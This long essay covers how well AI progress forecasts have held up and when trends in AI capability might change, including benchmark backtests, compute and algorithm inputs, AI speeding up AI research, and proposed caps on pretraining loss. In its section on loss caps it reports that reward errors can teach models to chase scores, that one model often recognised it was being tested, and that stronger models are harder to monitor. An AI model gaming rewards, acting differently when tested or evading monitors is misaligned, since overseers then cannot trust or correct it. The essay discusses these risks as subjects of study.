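The date Cotra forecast has not come, but we can check one of her inputs. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that, for language models, the computation needed had halved about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces it by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 33,000. An error of that size in one assumption can move the forecast by decades.

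### The MATH test

MATH is a collection of competition math problems that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, when the best model solved 6.9 percent of them. Accuracy was rising slowly with model size, and they extrapolated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40 percent. In June 2022 Google's Minerva reached 50.3 percent with 540 billion parameters, about 23 orders of magnitude fewer. Minerva had trained on a lot of mathematical text, wrote out its reasoning, and chose its most common answer across many attempts. A chart of accuracy against model size could not have predicted these changes, and scores so close to zero give little information about how fast accuracy will rise later.

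Professional forecasters did better than that but were still far too cautious. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had helped create MATH, commissioned a forecasting contest from Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. His *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the first forecasts with the results. The forecast for MATH in June 2022 was 12.7 percent. For the exam questions in MMLU, the forecast was 57 percent and the result was 68 percent. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Scores on a video benchmark also rose somewhat faster than they expected, but image classifiers' resistance to deliberately misleading pictures improved somewhat more slowly.

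Google published the Minerva result on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7 percent, so a delay of one day would have made the forecast for MATH slightly too high instead of far too low. The comparison with the longer forecasts doesn't depend on the exact day. The contestants didn't expect 52 percent until June 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly high. Another group, whom he paid about $2,500 for a careful forecast, had put the chance of exceeding 50 percent by 2026 at only about one in four.

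Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 by listing possible sources of improvement and estimating how much each would add. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6 percent, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result at the 66th. He had forgotten, though, that bigger models would also train on more data. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5 percent, even though Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing models would already give about 74.

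### Five benchmarks in 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had more data to extrapolate from. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people predicted the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. In February 2025, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted scores on three of the same benchmarks from trends alone. It fitted a straight line relating models' release dates to their ratings in Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, and then used an S-curve to convert ratings to benchmark scores.

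The table compares both sets of forecasts with the outcomes in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The starting scores include o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. RE-Bench tests machine-learning engineering, and a score of 1 matches a reference solution by human experts.

| Benchmark | Start | Apollo Research | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
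| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 87% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 25% | | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | | 40% | 41% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the survey median missed by 10 points on average, compared with 30 for a forecast of no change. On SWE-bench and Cybench, the trend forecast missed by 11 points on average and the survey by 14, but two benchmarks are too few for that gap to show which method is better. Both methods were too high on SWE-bench and too low on Cybench.

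The trend forecast did much worse on RE-Bench, but the comparison is unfair because the forecast was for agents that nobody had specially optimised, whereas the result is the best reported score and covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Apollo Research expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The actual date fell within the interval, but an interval of almost eight years is a weak test of the forecast. Apollo Research also warned that its forecasts might be too low because nearly all its data came from models that did not reason at length before answering. The forecasts did turn out to be too low for Cybench and RE-Bench, but not for SWE-bench.

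The survey's respondents did worse on questions other than benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that tripling the correct one would still have given only about $19 billion. Respondents overestimated the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2 percent when only about 0.6 percent did.

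They also gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 30 percent for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and 65 percent for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. Three questions are too few to judge forecasters by, but there is no sign here of the skill they showed on benchmarks.

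### A backtest of the time horizon

We can check METR's two trends from March 2025, a doubling every seven months and a faster doubling every 3 to 5 months, against the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. Starting from one hour, doubling every d months over those 20 months gives a forecast of 2^(20/d) hours.

| Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | When the forecast reaches 27 hours |
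|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 102 hours | May 2026 |
| 4 months | 32 hours | October 2026 |
| 5 months | 16 hours | March 2027 |
| 7 months | 7 hours | December 2027 |

The seven-month trend was too low by a factor of almost four, while the four-month trend was only about 19 percent too high. But a forecaster who preferred the recent data could have defended any forecast from 16 to 102 hours, so the close match depends on picking the middle of that range.

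Most of the difference comes from the period used for the fit. The seven-month figure was fitted to models released since 2019, so it averaged the slow early years with the faster recent ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the newer models on more tasks, but a fit over the whole period still gave 196 days, or a little over six months. Starting from one hour, that rate would have given less than 9 hours.

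*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), published in August 2025, gave doubling times for AI's time horizon of about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. GPT-5 had just reached a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Extrapolating from there to late November 2026 gives about 25, 13 and 11 hours respectively. The 2025 rate, which came from the shortest period, was the most accurate.

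A window can also be too short, because the trend then mostly reflects noise in individual measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 had about two and a half times the horizon of Opus 4.5, which came out two and a half months earlier. A line through those two models doubles about every two months and predicts roughly 360 hours for November 2026, about 13 times too many. A long window, however, averages over any trend break. Forecasters could tell in hindsight that the 2024 break was real, but in March 2025 there was little evidence for it.

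The change of tasks makes all these errors uncertain. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its tasks at the time. The one-hour starting point therefore comes from an easier set of tasks than the 27-hour result, which couldn't have been measured reliably on the old set. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often shifts horizons by a factor of two in either direction. If that applies to the new tasks too, the comparable figure could be between 13.5 and 54 hours, which implies a doubling time of 3.5 to 5.3 months. The backtest is strong evidence against a doubling time of seven months, but it doesn't show whether four months was a better forecast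 than five.

Even the four-month forecast may have succeeded partly by luck. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The time horizons of 2024 models were rising through part of that easier range. A forecaster who knew this in March 2025 would have wrongly expected horizons to grow more slowly afterwards. Models improved fast enough to keep up the pace on harder tasks.

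### Extrapolation against judgment

Expert judgment has not consistently done better or worse than extrapolating trends. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. The superforecasters' first estimates gave a 5 percent chance that any model would exceed 55 percent on the MATH benchmark by 2024. According to Steinhardt, they had failed to anticipate the model Minerva, which came out at about the time they were answering. The institute reported in 2025 that, across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. The superforecasters' median date for AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

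In 2023, Steinhardt ranked the forecasters by how well they had predicted progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. He placed himself and Metaculus, a website that pools public forecasts, joint first, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind. He was grading his own forecasts, the ranking covered only two questions, and the groups had answered at different times. Still, the ranking suggests that knowledge of the field helped more than general forecasting skill.

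Other well-informed people have been too optimistic about the speed of progress. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025, more than three times GPT-5's horizon. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, SWE-bench scores reach 85 percent by the end of that August. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the best score was then 75 percent, and it was only 81 percent at the end of the year.

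In January 2026, Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60 percent chance that it would be between 15 and 40. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she guessed higher in case the recent acceleration was real. Opus 4.6 already reached 12 hours in February. In March, Cotra publicly called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

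The record reached 27 hours in November, so her January forecast looks much better than her revision. At METR's current doubling time, the record would reach about 35 hours by the end of December, which is still inside her original range. The new tasks may not match the ones she had in mind, so her revision could still be right for the old kind of task. In January she also forecast a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Claude Fable 5.2 had already scored 174 in November.

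Cotra also expected that AI would probably not write a paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal in 2026. By the summer, with AI proving dozens of theorems, she had decided that this forecast was wrong, though *Hurtling through 2026* concedes that the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed. Verbal forecasts like this one are harder to score than numerical ones, even when they describe what people want to know.

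In practice the two methods overlap, since most expert forecasters start with a trend and then adjust it. The adjustments that helped tended to be based on a specific, checkable source of change, like Steinhardt's list of ways to improve on MATH. On Cybench, by contrast, many respondents would have made better forecasts by following the trend. Epoch AI suspects they ignored it because the benchmark seemed hard, or because they expected companies to conceal how good their models were at hacking.

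### What gets predicted, and what gets remembered

Forecasts have been most accurate for hardware prices and for benchmark scores about a year ahead, when models could already solve a fair share of the problems. They have been poor for benchmarks on which models still scored near zero, for revenue and for public reaction, where forecasters had less past data to extrapolate from, or none.

A correct benchmark forecast can still be a poor guide to AI's usefulness. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolates the length of tasks that AI models can complete and compares the results with what OpenAI and Google report about their own work. By his extrapolation, models in September 2026 should have completed 80 percent of tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. OpenAI's figure for real work inside the company was about 12 minutes, or 133 times less. Part of that gap comes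 from the extrapolation itself. METR's November figure of 27 hours was for a 50 percent success rate, which might correspond to 7 hours at 80 percent, so Naam's starting figure was perhaps four times too high. Correcting it would still leave a gap of more than thirtyfold. Naam discusses the objections that some real tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, but neither seems likely to explain all of the remaining gap.

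The record is also biased, because people remember forecasts that came true. Suppose 200 people each pick a year at random between 2001 and 2100 for some milestone. Whenever it happens, about ten of them will probably be within two years, and those ten will seem to have predicted it well. We hear more about Moravec and Kurzweil today than about the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

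Forecasters' own accounts have the same problem. Kurzweil judged that 86 percent of his 147 predictions for 2009 were correct, but volunteers who later assessed a similar list judged that under half were. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* says that most people dismissed GPT-3 at first, and that within months researchers were explaining how they had predicted it all along. The annual State of AI Report has a page headed "The Calls We Got Right", which includes a forecast about opposition to data centres that its publishers had graded as only partly right. But the report also publishes a list that marks partial results.

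Contests avoid much of this, because the organisers fix the questions in advance and score every answer. But people still choose which results to cite. Steinhardt's contest had four benchmarks, and almost everyone who cites it mentions MATH, where the forecasts were furthest off. Few mention the image classifiers, which improved more slowly than forecasters expected. Gwern predicted in 2022 that larger models would solve the image-classifier problem without further research, and he later marked the prediction "not yet proven".

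## When should a trend in AI progress be expected to change?

The pace of AI progress depends on how fast inputs grow and how much a given increase in inputs improves performance. Suppose ten times the computation adds 9 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and companies multiply their computation by ten every 18 months. Scores then rise by 6 points a year. If companies slow to a tenfold increase every three years, scores rise by only 3 points a year, although each tenfold increase still adds 9. To predict when a trend will change, we need to know which inputs drive it and what could speed up or slow down the growth of each.

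### The inputs behind recent progress

Ho and colleagues separated computation from everything else with this formula:

C = k · ln F + b

C is a model's capability in their units, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is the gain from more computation, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models within a generation share methods. The best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points. Better methods accounted for about 0.3 units of this rise. Growth in computation of about 4.4-fold a year would account for the other 0.25.

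Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, so a model needs less computation to reach a given performance. A gain of 0.3 in b has the same effect as multiplying computation by e^(0.3/0.168), or about six. A company could therefore match last year's best model with a sixth of the computation. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction, mostly because k differs between the Llama generations.

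Since b covers everything except training computation, it includes better data and post-training. Post-training alone can add a lot. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives figures from Kaplan's charts in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a pretraining loss of 0.279. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5, a gain of more than 10 points in eight months. The effect of better data is harder to isolate because companies usually change their data and methods at the same time.

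*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) pointed out that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply each other, so forecasters should track both. The relative importance of hardware and algorithms may have changed since then. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) concluded that more computation had probably contributed most of the recent gains, but Kaplan now says that better algorithms have contributed most.

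Kaplan's main evidence is that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, at most about 170 times what Chinchilla took in 2022. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification that the figure includes post-training. A commenter there adds that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. But he considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies also need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data.

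### If computation stopped growing

If computation stopped growing but methods kept improving, these estimates imply that capability would rise by 0.3 units a year instead of 0.55. Ho and colleagues found that METR's time horizon is roughly proportional to e^(3.69C), where C is capability, so the horizon would double every 7.5 months instead of every 4.1. Over three years, it would grow about 28-fold instead of 440-fold.

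This assumes that researchers would find better methods just as fast without more computation for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes instead that improvements in methods depend on investment in computation, and concludes that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of computation. The table applies both assumptions to the same starting point.

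| Growth of computation | Doubling time, methods improve regardless | Doubling time, methods depend on computation |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4-fold a year | 4.1 months | 4.1 months |
| Twofold a year | 5.4 months | 8.8 months |
| None | 7.5 months | No growth |

The truth probably lies in between. A company whose computing power had stopped growing could still run as many experiments as the year before, but it would eventually use up the ideas it could test at that scale. The 7.5-month doubling time is also uncertain, because Ho and colleagues' range for progress at fixed computation, 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, gives doubling times from 4.5 to 22 months.

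### Limits on chips, power, money and data

Money may run short before anything else does. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on computation, and each dollar buys 40 percent more every year. To keep its computation growing 4.4-fold a year, the company would have to increase its spending about 3.1-fold each year, reaching about $300 billion a year after five years. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, forecasts more than $10 trillion of investment in AI by the end of the decade. They discuss whether so much borrowing could raise interest rates enough to cause a debt crisis.

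Power and chips leave more room for growth, at least for single training runs. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that a company could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, 2,000 times Kaplan's 10²⁶. They expected electric power to be the tightest limit, followed by chip production. But companies also need chips to run experiments and serve customers, so total demand could reach these limits much sooner than the size of single runs suggests.

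We can estimate the limit on text in the same way. With Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 18 trillion tokens. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people have publicly posted about 300 trillion tokens of usable text. Training on all of it once, at the same ratio, would take about 270 times as many operations. Companies that train smaller models on more text will run out sooner, and those that repeat text or generate more of it will run out later.

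A slowdown in one input doesn't always slow the trend. The computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024 than in 2023, yet ECI scores have risen faster, because companies found better methods, especially in post-training. An extrapolation from computing capacity alone would have wrongly predicted a slowdown.

### AI doing AI research

AI could also speed up the trend by helping to improve its own methods. METR found that Anthropic's progress on its internal version of the ECI had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the estimate was 1.4, perhaps because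 the index understated Anthropic's earlier scores or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change, and that it tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If both figures are right, then without help from AI, Anthropic would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

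A faster pace isn't yet a feedback loop. If AI help doubles the pace once, the trend becomes a steeper straight line. In a feedback loop, better models speed up research, which produces still better models, and the line keeps getting steeper. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to estimate which will happen once AI does all the research and computation stays fixed:

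r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, a doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency. That more than doubles the effective number of AI researchers, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the researchers improve, so progress slows. The table shows a simple model in which efficiency takes 5 months to double at first.

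| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 13 months |
| 1 | 5 months | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 months |
| 0.5 | 5 months | 10 | 20 | 40 | 75 months |

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson splits the loop into three steps: better models do more research work, more work produces more research effort in total, and more effort produces better models. He finds the evidence for the first step much stronger than he had expected, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful work. He changed his mind less about the second step, because research also needs experiments. Suppose half of a project's time goes to writing code and half to waiting for experiments. Making the coding ten times as fast would make the project about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Davidson argues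 that Anthropic's doubling rules out the strongest views about such bottlenecks, but that bottlenecks could still appear later.

According to Mowshowitz, one of METR's main conclusions is that it saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research should produce repeated speedups, and OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have sped up only once, which nostalgebraist suggests may be because of reinforcement learning. There is fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but it covers only about a year, which is too short to distinguish a one-time gain from the start of a loop.

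### Methods that work only at scale

Another problem with the estimate of r is that some methods help only slightly in small training runs but much more in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, the older networks they replaced. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By contrast, one common way of adjusting a model's parameters had about the same advantage over another at every scale.

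If much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from applying methods at ever larger scales, efficiency will improve more slowly once computation stops growing. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025, and with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and new methods in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so efficiency seems to have improved 3.3-fold. But if the company had used the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the resulting model, so the gain at fixed computation is only 2.5-fold.

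On a logarithmic scale, the smaller gain is about three quarters of the larger. Correcting for this would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, which changes the prediction from an explosion to a slowdown. Davidson still expects the bias to be small, because he guesses that companies measure their efficiency every few months. Computation grows little in that time, and by the next measurement the new method is part of the baseline, so its increasing advantage doesn't count again. Outsiders can't check this guess, and Davidson asks companies to publish the data.

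The same problem affects the forecast for a world where computation stops growing. Ho and colleagues assumed that a method saves the same share of computation at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. If the savings increase with scale, their figure of 0.3 units a year is too high for that case.

### Slowing down on purpose

Companies and governments can also change the trend deliberately, which past data would not predict. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. At 20 ECI points a year, a six-week delay amounts to only about 2 points, which is within the usual margin of error. A longer or shared slowdown would be easier to see, but Leicht (2026) observes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what "pacing" AI would mean or how to enforce it. He expects governments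 to try pacing anyway.

A temporary limit might delay progress without removing much of it. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue that companies under Pachocki's proposed cap on loss would keep finding better algorithms and save them for later. If efficiency improved sixfold during a one-year cap, a company could use the whole gain in its first training run afterwards. Progress would look flat for a year and then jump, so extrapolating from the flat year would badly underestimate what followed. They still support a cap, because the extra time is valuable and companies might lift it gradually, but they would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well.

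Public data can also show a slowdown that isn't happening inside the companies. In August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, while its best released model, Fable 5.1, had a loss of 0.248. In November its best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. If companies released fewer of their strongest models, progress would appear to slow in the public data even though research had not slowed.

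### When a measure becomes a limit

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Banks, for example, respond to a limit on one kind of lending by doing more of another. Loss has been a useful guide to ability partly because companies had no reason to manipulate it, but Kaplan argues that a cap on loss alone would give them one.

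A company could easily make a model's loss look worse. It could change how it reduces the learning rate late in pretraining, train the model partly on something other than next-token prediction, or let its training text drift away from the format of the test. According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects that such changes need not leave the model weaker after reinforcement learning. They would also cost the company almost no revenue, since customers don't pay for low loss. A company could look worse on the ECI only by selling worse products or lying about its scores.

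A cap based on loss can fail even if everyone is honest. GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876 and scores 137 on Anthropic's index, while o3 has a loss of 0.902 and scores 149. A cap that blocked models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Kaplan, quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), says that loss tends to give a lower bound on ability, "but not an upper bound."

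Finally, a cap would give companies a reason to build smaller base models and use much more reinforcement learning, so the old relation between loss and ability would no longer hold. Kaplan worries that this would also be less safe, because a mistake in a reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's audits, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. This evidence is preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested. But Kaplan acknowledges that models with lower loss are harder to monitor, because they can do more without writing out their reasoning.

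He proposes keeping loss as an early warning and combining it with scores for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI research AI is doing. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results. Companies may find several measures harder to manipulate than one, though each could still become less useful once it was used as a limit.

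Computation is already becoming less useful as a legal threshold, without anyone manipulating it. California and New York both define frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that. Anthropic has asked them to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model trained with just over 10²⁵ operations would match one that needed just over 10²⁶ about 16 months earlier.

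### Why forecasters still disagree

People who have seen much the same data still make very different forecasts, partly because they are forecasting different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
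| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

Patel's forecast depends on AI research being one of the first jobs that AI automates. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) argues from AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answers, and predicts that automated research would produce a great deal of progress in a single year. Patel doesn't think current models can replace most office workers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that their poor ability to learn on the job limits their usefulness. His forecast therefore requires that AIs doing AI research can fix this weakness before it stops them from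 doing that research.

Erdil, who has studied the returns to research effort, gives the loop less weight. He argued in 2025 that research depends on experiments and computation as well as clever researchers, so faster thinking alone speeds it up less than many expect. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 above 50 percent. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the two agree that a 20 percent chance and a 50 percent chance are not hugely different, since either would justify preparing for an explosion now.

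Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that AI's capabilities determine how quickly it affects the economy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will take much longer to change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They could accept all the charts of ECI scores that Patel uses and still expect slower economic effects.

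The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had to consider every mainly non-physical occupation, so its dates depend on the one where AI takes longest. If AI reached the required standard in occupations at an even rate from 2028 to 2050, it would reach it in half of them by 2039 but not in all of them until 2050. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before the summer's mathematical results, and the question assumed that the milestone would happen this century. The panel's late dates don't show that it expected little progress before then, although superforecasters have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in the past.

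### Rules for extrapolating

A forecaster should project the measurable quantity closest to the outcome they want to predict. To predict when AI will do an accountant's job, scores on real accounting tasks are a better starting point than pretraining loss. The forecaster then needs to estimate separately, with its own margin of error, how those scores translate into work that employers will hand over to AI.

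It also helps to state which inputs have to keep growing for a trend to continue. Ho and colleagues extrapolated 0.55 units a year from late 2025, which implied an ECI score of roughly 167 in November 2026, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Ho and colleagues had warned that slower growth in computation could make the forecast too high, and that AI help with research could make it too low. Because they named these inputs, a reader can ask which of them changed.

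An apparent change in trend should hold up across several choices of time window, since a short window picks up noise as well as real changes. When Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting accelerations on simulated data, it usually found a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of cases with no acceleration. If one period in ten contains a real acceleration and the method catches all of them, about 23 percent of its alarms will be real. Other evidence, such as a known change in training methods, can help confirm an alarm.

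The range of a forecast should widen the further ahead it extends. Starting from METR's time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, doubling times of 3.5 and 7 months give horizons of about 290 and 90 hours after one year, a factor of three apart. After three years, they give about 34,000 and 950 hours, or roughly 17 years and half a year of full-time work. Even that range doesn't account for another trend break.
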